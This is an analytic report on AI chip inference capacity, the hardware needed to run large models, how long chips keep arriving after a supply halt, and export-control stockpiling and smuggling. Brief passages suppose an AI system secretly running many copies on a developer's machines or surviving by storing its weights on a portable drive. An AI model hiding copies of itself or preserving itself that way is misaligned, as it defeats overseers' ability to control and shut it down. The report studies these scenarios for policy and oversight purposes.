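The table applies these limits to a GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked Blackwell chips equivalent to about 180 H100s. The first four rows are calculated from Epoch AI's inputs, and the last converts Epoch AI's own estimate of output.

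| Limit | Copies per rack | Copies per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 160,000 | 890 |
| Memory size, contexts of 8,000 tokens | 46,000 | 260 |
| Memory size, contexts of 128,000 tokens | 2,900 | 16 |
| Memory speed in practice, 128,000 tokens | 800 | 4 |
| The same contexts, read afresh for every 1,000 tokens written | 300 | 1.7 |

For the fourth row, a copy that writes 35 tokens a second has 29 milliseconds for each token. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware and found that real systems lost about 5 milliseconds per step to delays and reached only 30% of their rated memory speed. At that speed, the rack can read about 4 terabytes in the remaining 24 milliseconds, which is enough for the weights and 800 caches. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, can multiply this number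 by up to about three.

The last row is probably too pessimistic for AI agents. Epoch AI assumes every request is new, so the model must read 128,000 tokens before it writes 1,000, but an agent mostly reuses material it has already processed. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high in agentic work, although the stored caches then fill the chips' fast memory and operators have to move some of them to ordinary memory or disks. A well-run system would probably run between 300 and 2,400 long-context copies per rack.

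### Tokens and copies for whole fleets

Epoch AI applied its model to the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's computing capacity. Together, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token contexts, 6 billion with 25,000-token contexts (typical of agentic coding requests) and 500 million with 128,000-token contexts. The next table divides these totals by 35 tokens a second and scales them to the three cases by H100e.

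| Context length | 32 H100e | OpenAI's fleet | Installed base, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2,200 copies | 120 million | 1.1 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 650 | 35 million | 320 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 54 | 2.9 million | 27 million |

Scaling by H100e assumes that every chip handles inference as well as a Blackwell chip of the same arithmetic speed. Older chips do worse, so the right-hand column is too high. The overestimate is probably no more than a factor of two, because Blackwell chips alone account for about half of each figure. The fleet figures also assume that every chip runs inference rather than training.

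Epoch AI calibrated its theory against measured speeds, but even the largest tests were much smaller than the full racks behind the headline figures. Before Epoch AI adjusted for real losses, the theory overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though it did better at high throughput. An error of two or three times in either direction would not be surprising. Epoch AI also guesses that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in April 2026, is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and the same chips could run fewer copies of a larger model.

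Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together currently process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. At 8,000-token contexts, the Blackwell chips alone could process about 180 billion a second. Many of the chips are busy with training, but the gap suggests that a system with access to a developer's machines could run a great many copies before ordinary users noticed a shortage. This room may not last, because Epoch AI's proxies for demand are growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold.

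### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has since built a measure specifically for agents, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the workload in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"). Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score depends on how many such requests it can serve at once. This workload is closer to how agents behave than the one in Epoch AI's earlier model, in which every request started with nothing in the cache.

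By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but only about 2.5 times as much when measured in H100e. The Index therefore weights each H100e of GB300 capacity about three times as heavily as an H100e of H200 capacity.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, much faster than 8-bit capacity. According to iXBT, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak capacity by mid-2026 but about 73% of its agentic capacity, and Google's TPUv7 accounted for another 14%. A government that wanted to limit AI agents on the existing stock could therefore concentrate on the data centres with the newest chips and still cover most of the agentic capacity.

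At that rate, delaying a halt by a year would leave agents with 4.6 times as much capacity. Growth will probably be slower over the next year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the growth of the total should gradually fall towards that rate. The step from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, is also smaller, at about 2.2-fold.

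The Index describes what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the Index implied. This is a reason to at least halve any estimate of the number of agents based on Index scores. The growth figures are more reliable, because an error that affects all chips about equally cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's.

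However, it may not affect all chips equally. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of real coding agents on a system and measures how many agents the system can serve at once without falling below set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. That is a 41-fold difference, compared with an eightfold difference in the Index.

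Model size probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At four bits each, its weights take up 800 of the roughly 1,130 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H200s, leaving little room for caches. NVIDIA, which has an interest in making its new products look good, claims that the GB300's per-megawatt advantage over the H200 is as much as 15-fold for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 80-fold for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for one H200 server even at four bits. Older chips may therefore contribute very little to running the largest models but remain useful for smaller ones.

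The measured figures agree reasonably well with the estimates for whole fleets. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e could serve about 40 million such agents if they were all GB300s, or 2.4 million if they were all H200s.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast uses memory speed rather than arithmetic speed to estimate the number of AI research agents. Dean expects a leading company to have the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100 chips at the end of 2027 and to run about a million copies of an agent on 6% of them. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

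Six per cent of that fleet is 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e, so each H100e would generate roughly 560 to 740 tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimate for 25,000-token contexts works out at about 700. The match is partly luck, because Dean relies on specialised inference chips and large gains in software efficiency by 2027, while Epoch AI's estimate is for an existing model running on chips already sold. Dean's agents also generate tokens about 19 times faster than the 35 a second that Epoch AI assumes. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between each copy's speed and the cost per token. Speeding up each copy means serving fewer copies at a time, which reduces the chips' total output. Ordinary GPUs could match the speed of Dean's agents only with a heavy loss of total output, if at all.

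The forecast is old for this field, but its estimates of the stock have been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. The 2025 figure is slightly below Epoch AI's, and sales had probably almost reached 40 million by the end of September 2026.

If Dean's output per chip were possible today, 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would run about 100,000 of these fast copies. Dean allocates much larger shares of the leading company's computing to other uses, with 35% for research experiments and 20% for generating training data. An AI system doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips would probably run short of capacity for experiments long before it ran short of researchers.

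### The smallest footprint of a running model

The minimum number of chips needed to run one copy of a model depends mostly on their memory, since the weights have to fit in it. The table gives this number for three open models at four bits per parameter, assuming 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, 141 on an H200 and about 288 on a GB300.

| Model | Weights | H100s | H200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
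| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | 500 GB | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 800 GB | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,400 GB | 18 | 10 | 5 |

A copy also needs a little more memory for its cache. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so after loading Kimi K2.6 it has 140 gigabytes left, enough for the caches of about 30 copies with 128,000-token contexts. Two GB300s would have room for about 16.

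Kimi K2.6 is close to the level GPT-5 reached in August 2025, according to Epoch AI, but well short of the best models of late 2026. Developers of closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but even a model of 10 trillion parameters, ten times as large as Kimi K2.6, would fit on 18 GB300s or eight H100 servers. That hardware fills a few racks at most. The chips in service worldwide at the end of 2025 had about two million times the capacity of a single H100 server.

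A system that only needed to survive could do so with less computing power. It could run slowly, with its weights in ordinary computer memory, or stop running for a while and leave a copy of its weights on a disk. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive.

Training a successor takes far more computing capacity than running a model. To finish within nine months at 40% utilisation, a run of GPT-4's size needs about 1,100 H100e in one place, and a run of Grok 4's size needs about 26,000. The larger run needs more than 3,000 times the capacity of the H100 server that can run Kimi K2.6, but less than 0.2% of the chips in service at the end of 2025.

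## How soon after a halt would chips stop arriving?

New chips would keep entering service for one to three months after a halt on deliveries, and for three to six months after a halt on sales. If foundries, the factories that make the logic dies, started no new wafers, chips would keep arriving for seven to ten months. A halt on chipmaking tools alone would not stop chips from arriving. These differences come from the time a chip spends at each step between silicon wafer and working server.

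### From wafer to working server

Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. In a separate methodology, it estimates that the wafer, which holds dozens of dies, is completed roughly 10 weeks before shipment. The later steps are less well documented.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Foundry makes the logic dies | about 16 weeks before shipment |
| Foundry finishes the wafer | about 10 weeks before shipment (range 8 to 14) |
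| Wafer testing and cutting | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Packaging with memory, final assembly and testing | about 8 weeks |
| Server assembly and delivery | no firm figure |
| Installation | about 3 months in early 2025, "within weeks" by late 2025 |
| New building with power, if the buyer needs one | up to two years |

Memory reaches the packaging plant separately from the logic die, and its production may start earlier. In a study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip.

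Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers that hold Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company receives them. The lag between sale and deployment can therefore include server assembly and delivery as well as installation.

The installation figures come from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It told investors in May 2025 that hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". CoreWeave has a strong incentive to install chips quickly because idle ones earn no rent, so other owners may be slower. Epoch AI used such evidence to inform its assumed lags of one and two quarters for the whole industry. If installation now takes a month, a one-quarter lag leaves about two months for server assembly and delivery, which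 seems plausible.

A lack of power could delay some chips for much longer. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and a buyer whose building is late may have chips it can't plug in. There seems to be no public count of such chips. The estimate of 8 to 14 million H100e sold but not yet running in October 2026 doesn't show how many there are, because it is based on the same assumed lags. If many chips were waiting for power, the true number would be higher, and those chips would enter service only as construction finished, however long the halt had lasted.

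### Where the halt falls

The test case is the end of 2025, with 20 million H100e sold and either 16 or 12 million operational. The table ignores wear and assumes that sales were 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and, without a halt, would grow 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

| Halt on | Last arrivals | Final base, starting from 16 million | Final base, starting from 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
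| Delivery to data centres | 1 to 3 months | 17 to 20 million | 13 to 16 million |
| Sales | 3 to 6 months | 20 million (+25%) | 20 million (+67%) |
| New wafers at foundries | 7 to 10 months | 26.5 million (+66%) | 26.5 million (+121%) |
| Chipmaking tools | none | 32 million after a year, still rising | 28 million after a year, still rising |

A halt on delivery would stop chips arriving soonest, because it blocks every chip that has not yet reached a data centre. Only chips that buyers already have could still enter service. It would also be the hardest halt to enforce, since inspectors would have to watch data centres all over the world instead of a few factories.

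After a halt on sales, every chip already sold still arrives, so the installed base ends at 20 million H100e whether the lag is one quarter or two. With a longer lag, fewer of those chips are running on the first day of the halt, and the rest take longer to arrive. In October 2026, with about 39 million H100e sold and 25 to 31 million running, the installed base would have grown by another 26% to 56% after the same halt.

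The effect would depend partly on how a government defined a sale. If it counted the purchase of a finished server, the halt would cover chips at Dell or Supermicro even though Nvidia had already booked the revenue. An export ban would let even more chips through, because domestic buyers could take them.

The foundry row assumes that foundries start no new wafers but finish the ones in progress. About 16 weeks of chips would then still ship, or 6.5 million H100e at the projected rate of sales. If foundries also stopped work on unfinished wafers, this would fall to about 10 weeks, or 4 million H100e. If TSMC's packaging lines closed on the same day, few chips would ship beyond those already complete.

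These cases share a simple rule. While the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, each week of supply left in the pipeline adds about 1.8% to the installed base:

*final base = base at the start × 2.5^(weeks left in the pipeline ÷ 52)*

A 13-week pipeline gives growth of 26%, and a 29-week pipeline (16 weeks to finish and ship the chips, 13 to put them into service) gives 67%. Governments would limit late arrivals more by moving the halt from the foundry to the point of sale than by starting the foundry halt a month or two earlier.

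### Why a halt on tools is so slow

The last row of the table assumes that factories keep producing 4 million H100e a quarter with the tools they already have. After one year, the installed base would be 32 million H100e in the one-quarter case, compared with 39 million if growth had continued. After two years, it would be 48 million, compared with about 98 million.

Even this may overstate the effect. Dean splits the annual growth of computing capacity into a 1.65-fold increase in chip area produced and a 1.35-fold improvement in computing per unit of area. A tools halt would mainly slow the first. Designers could still improve their chips, and some could move to TSMC's existing 3-nanometre lines. If capacity per chip kept improving at Dean's rate, the installed base after two years would be about 58 million H100e.

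A halt that covered only ASML's lithography machines would have even less effect. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. TSMC could therefore make several times as many AI dies by taking capacity from other products. Packaging was the tighter limit, but analysts expected TSMC's packaging capacity to rise from 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 90,000–110,000 a year later. To hold AI chip output flat, a halt would have to include equipment for packaging and memory.

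Cutting off memory would stop chips arriving much sooner. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $3.8 billion of raw materials, and Epoch AI assumes that raw materials for AI chips are mostly high-bandwidth memory. If three-quarters of the total is for AI chips and memory costs $15 per gigabyte, this would supply about 660,000 B300 chips. Nvidia would use that up in about seven weeks at its late-2025 rate of sales. The memory makers would have some stock of their own, so the real interval would be longer.

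### Chips in suppliers' hands

Nvidia's accounts also allow a rough check on the length of the pipeline. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of unfinished products and another $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at production cost. About three-quarters of each was probably for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, so the AI share of the finished products alone was equivalent to about a million B200s.

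Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably held for Chinese customers until the United States allowed the sales. If the million finished chips included those H200s, the stock amounted to about 1.5 million H100e, but if all million were Blackwell chips, it was closer to 2.6 million.

The unfinished products represent at least another million chips. The number could be higher because a half-made chip has cost less than a complete one. A million chips was close to a quarter of Nvidia's annual output at the time, which is about what one would expect if chips take nine to twelve weeks to finish after leaving the foundry. The count excludes wafers still inside TSMC, which don't yet appear in Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI makes no comparable estimate for Google or Amazon, which mostly put their own chips straight into use.

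A halt on sales would leave all this stock in warehouses. Finished chips could reach data centres within weeks if the halt ended or someone evaded it, so a government would need to guard them or at least count them. A halt at the foundry would not leave such a reserve for long, because suppliers could still sell everything they had.

### If China stays out

In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei supplied 132,000 of about 4.5 million H100e, or 3%, according to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. The total is a little above the 4 million used in the table but within its margin of error. A halt that covered every other supplier in that count would have removed 97% of new capacity.

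Huawei's output is growing, though. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia makes 23 million H100e. Memory is what holds Huawei back, and its four sources of memory would fare differently under a halt:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and chips smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
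| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only the last row depends on foreign memory that has yet to enter China. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile behind the second row to run out during 2026, after which Huawei will have to rely on Chinese factories and smuggling. Huawei's output would reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

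The Council on Foreign Relations is more dismissive, arguing that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI finds a similar gap, nearly 200 to 1 in 2026, only when it excludes both foreign memory and the slower memory used in the 950PR. The difference matters because a halt abroad would probably affect the 950PR least.

Estimates of how many logic dies China can make vary even more. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies that year. SemiAnalysis thought more than 5 million smaller dies were possible in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC, China's leading foundry, gave Huawei half its output. As long as memory is the tighter limit, this disagreement has little effect on estimates of how many finished chips China can make.

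Once a halt begins, new output should be compared with the remaining stock of chips rather than with Nvidia's output, which would fall to zero. An extra 880,000 H100e a year is about 4% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but 44% of China's own stock at that date. The value of this output for running AI agents may also grow faster than its H100e count. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory, measured by memory speed, to rise from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028.

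Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that already uses such chips. It holds about 81,000 H100e, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, it could do a training run of Grok 4's size in about three months. That estimate is optimistic because of Huawei's software. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

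If a halt lasted several years, China's memory factories would matter more than its present output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in one year, roughly as much as was running worldwide at the end of 2025. The scenario assumes more memory production than outside forecasts predict. It would also be harder to achieve if toolmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States stopped supplying China, so a tools halt would be valuable over several years even though it does little in its first.

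### A real supply shock

The 2026 war in Iran tested what happens when chip factories lose some of their inputs. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped at the end of February, which cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and chip factories use helium to cool wafers.

Epoch AI predicted in *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) that AI chip production would continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. TSMC's electricity bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its factories. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. Epoch AI also expected chipmakers to outbid other users of helium, and governments to ration other industries' power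 first.

Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium to last until at least June, though liquid helium keeps for only about 45 days in its containers. A government that withheld a material to stop chip production would face a similar delay while factories used up their reserves.

South Korea's chip exports reached a record $32.8 billion in March (Fortune, 2026), but factories had begun most of those chips before the shock, so the figure is weak evidence of its effect. Google's TPUs are a better test. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. With a 16-week lead, factories would have started the dies in those chips between about mid-March and mid-June, after the strait had closed.

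A ceasefire in early April may have eased the pressure, so the episode does not show how long production could have continued under a complete closure. It does suggest that raising costs is a poor way to stop AI chip production, because the chips sell for several times what they cost to make and their makers can pay more for scarce inputs than almost anyone else. The war threatened planned data centres in Europe and Asia more than it threatened chip production. Epoch AI thought a rise of 10% to 20% in total costs could end some of those projects. Chips meant for those sites could still have gone to the United States, where gas prices had barely moved.

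## How much have buyers stockpiled before export controls?

US export controls on China are the closest real test of a chip supply halt. Since 2022, the United States has repeatedly cut off chips or components that Chinese companies were buying in bulk, usually after weeks or months of warning. Before two of these controls took effect, Chinese buyers received roughly one to five months' supply of finished chips. They stockpiled much more high-bandwidth memory, buying about 16 months' supply in one month.

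| Date | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China to comply. |
| October 2023 | The US bans the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaces them with the much weaker H20. |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory. |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, which ends sales. |
| July 2025 | The US allows the H20 again, but China then restricts imports. |
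| January 2026 | The US begins to license the more powerful H200. |
| November 2026 | The US bars its advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. |

### Why a warning brings purchases forward

A company that buys a chip six months early ties up money, and the chip loses value as better ones come out. But waiting costs more if a ban comes first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buying early adds $2,000 to the cost of a $12,000 chip, and that after a ban the buyer would have to pay a smuggler double the old price. Buying early then saves money on average if the chance of a ban is above one in six, so even a rumour can start a rush.

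Sellers hurry too, because they lose the revenue from any chips they haven't shipped by the deadline. A finished chip ships about four months after the foundry makes its logic die, so sellers with less notice than that can only ship existing stock, chips already in production or chips meant for other customers.

Orders are a poor measure of stockpiling. Cloud companies often order many months ahead anyway, Nvidia told the Chinese news service Yicai (Qian, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, 2023). Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to ask for more than they need. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards for over $35 billion, but one source expected Nvidia to deliver only 5% to 10% of the quantities requested (dpa-AFX, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

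### The A800 and H800 in 2023

By August 2023, Chinese companies feared that Washington would also ban the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

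The US announced the ban in mid-October 2023, with a 30-day grace period. Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. On 24 October, it disclosed that the government had made the rule effective immediately. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, reports that this put more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 at risk.

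So the companies probably received most of their orders for 2023 and little of what they had ordered for 2024. The 100,000 A800s come to about 30,000 H100e. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* puts Nvidia's 2023 earnings from all its Chinese customers at $10.3 billion, so the A800s cost about as much as Nvidia earned from those customers in five weeks. If all the orders for 2024 had arrived too, the total cost would have equaled about six months of those earnings.

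### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to analysts Epoch AI cites. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year for a ban on the H20 as well. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei Asia report, says they asked Nvidia for about a million more, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025.

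Total Chinese orders were larger still, at $16 billion or more in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. That is enough for about 1.4 million H20s at $11,400 each. Besides fear of a ban, the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek had set off a surge in demand, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited in techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025).

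Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter from February to April, which is about 400,000 chips and less than a third of the value of the orders. At the 2024 rate, buyers would have taken about 250,000 in a quarter, so the rush added perhaps 150,000. Even that may overstate its effect, because the H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue, the same share as in 2024. H20 sales had therefore grown no faster than Nvidia's other computing sales, though the ban stopped them a couple of weeks before the quarter ended.

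Many of the missing chips had been made but not shipped. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis analysis, estimates that Nvidia still had at least several hundred thousand H20s and H20Es (a version with more memory) in September 2025.

### What a million H20s can do

The H20's value depends heavily on how it is used. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips:

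*220,000 H100e ÷ 1.5 million H20s ≈ 0.15 H100e per H20*

A million H20s count as 150,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's installed base at the end of 2025. But H100e measures only arithmetic performance, and Patel and colleagues point out that the H20 has more memory than the H100.

When running Kimi K2.6, the open model used in earlier examples, a server with eight H100s has room in memory for the model and about 30 copies with 128,000-token contexts. A server with eight H20s has room for at least as many. It can do enough arithmetic for about 1,070 copies at 35 tokens a second, so the H20's slower arithmetic doesn't limit the number of copies. If the H20 also reads its memory about as fast as an H100, a million H20s can write text for at least as many agents as a million H100s, which is nearly seven times what their H100e count suggests.

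The H20 does much worse at reading new text, because a chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. Reading a 128,000-token prompt takes about 8×10¹⁵ operations, so a single H100 would need at least 4 seconds and an H20 at least 28. KrASIA reports that the H20 has a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth of its inference capability. The inference figure is reasonable for work that is mostly reading new prompts, but it is probably too low for agents, which mostly reuse text they have already processed.

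H20s are also more useful for training than their arithmetic speed suggests, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference. A control that limits arithmetic speed but not memory therefore lets buyers stockpile a lot of capacity for running agents.

### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei stockpiled parts rather than finished chips. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in violation of export controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at more than 2 million. Huawei obtained the dies through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

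Each Ascend 910C needs two of these dies, and the older 910B needs one. In 2025, Huawei was on course to produce about 653,000 of the 910C and 152,000 of the 910B, which would take 1.5 million dies. If a quarter of the dies are lost in packaging, as researchers at the Center for a New American Security have assumed, production would use 1.9 million. The store of 2.9 million would last about 18 months at that rate.

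Buyers stockpiled the memory much faster, and mostly legally. News of a planned US restriction leaked in August 2024. The government announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China between those two dates. China's total from all suppliers reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each.

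The 7 million stacks alone would supply about 860,000 910Cs, or 16 months of production at the 2025 rate. The true figure is somewhat lower because 910Bs use memory too. Huawei estimated that its stockpile would last a full year, according to CSIS sources cited by TrendForce.

Physical evidence supports the general picture of stockpiling, though not the exact numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

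This rush probably succeeded where the H20 rush failed because Samsung had more to sell than Nvidia did. Samsung had struggled to sell its memory to Western makers of AI chips, so it had the stock and the motive to ship as much as possible to China. Nvidia had plenty of other customers and was already short of chips.

### Chipmaking tools

Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled chipmaking machines. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected a US blacklisting that never came. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment for its own factories that year, 27% more than in 2023.

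These purchases were possible partly because US restrictions on tools usually exempt Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments have their own rules. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match a new US control, and sometimes never do. Chinese companies use the gap to order equipment that American firms can no longer sell them. Many of the main Japanese suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China.

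All these figures come from SemiAnalysis, which has long argued for tighter controls. If they are roughly right, the stockpiled chipmaking tools are a bigger problem for a long halt than the stockpiled dies and memory, because a tool can help make chips for years while a memory stack can be used in only one chip.

### The H200 in 2026

The H200 is unusual because the buyers' own government held back supply. In January 2026, the US began reviewing H200 export applications case by case. Its conditions included a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May, the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that the companies pulled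 back after guidance from Beijing.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia then announced it had stopped shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to October.

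The count of 600,000 comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters or through intermediaries, or it may still own them.

If the count is right, the Hong Kong stock amounts to about 600,000 H100e, or 30% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It could enter service quickly if Beijing changed its mind. A government planning a halt would have to look for stockpiles like this one as well as chips in data centres.

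### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the other way to get chips after a control takes effect, and it grew as the rules tightened. In one of the earliest estimates, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024.

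| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

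Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, using interviews and documents gathered by journalists. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

Epoch AI combines a similar count of sellers with an estimate based on court cases and investigations abroad, and gives the latter more weight. In the largest case, a US indictment accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. In another, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Few of these allegations have been proven in court, and Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of the 50,000 missing chips reached China.

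The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e. A simplified version of the calculation shows why the estimate is so uncertain. Suppose half of these chips reached China:

*150,000 H100e ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light = total smuggled*

The estimated total depends on what share of smuggling comes to light, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's median assumption is a quarter, which gives a total of 600,000 H100e. A share of 80% would lower the total to about 190,000, and a share of 10% would raise it to 1.5 million. The agreement between the estimates in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

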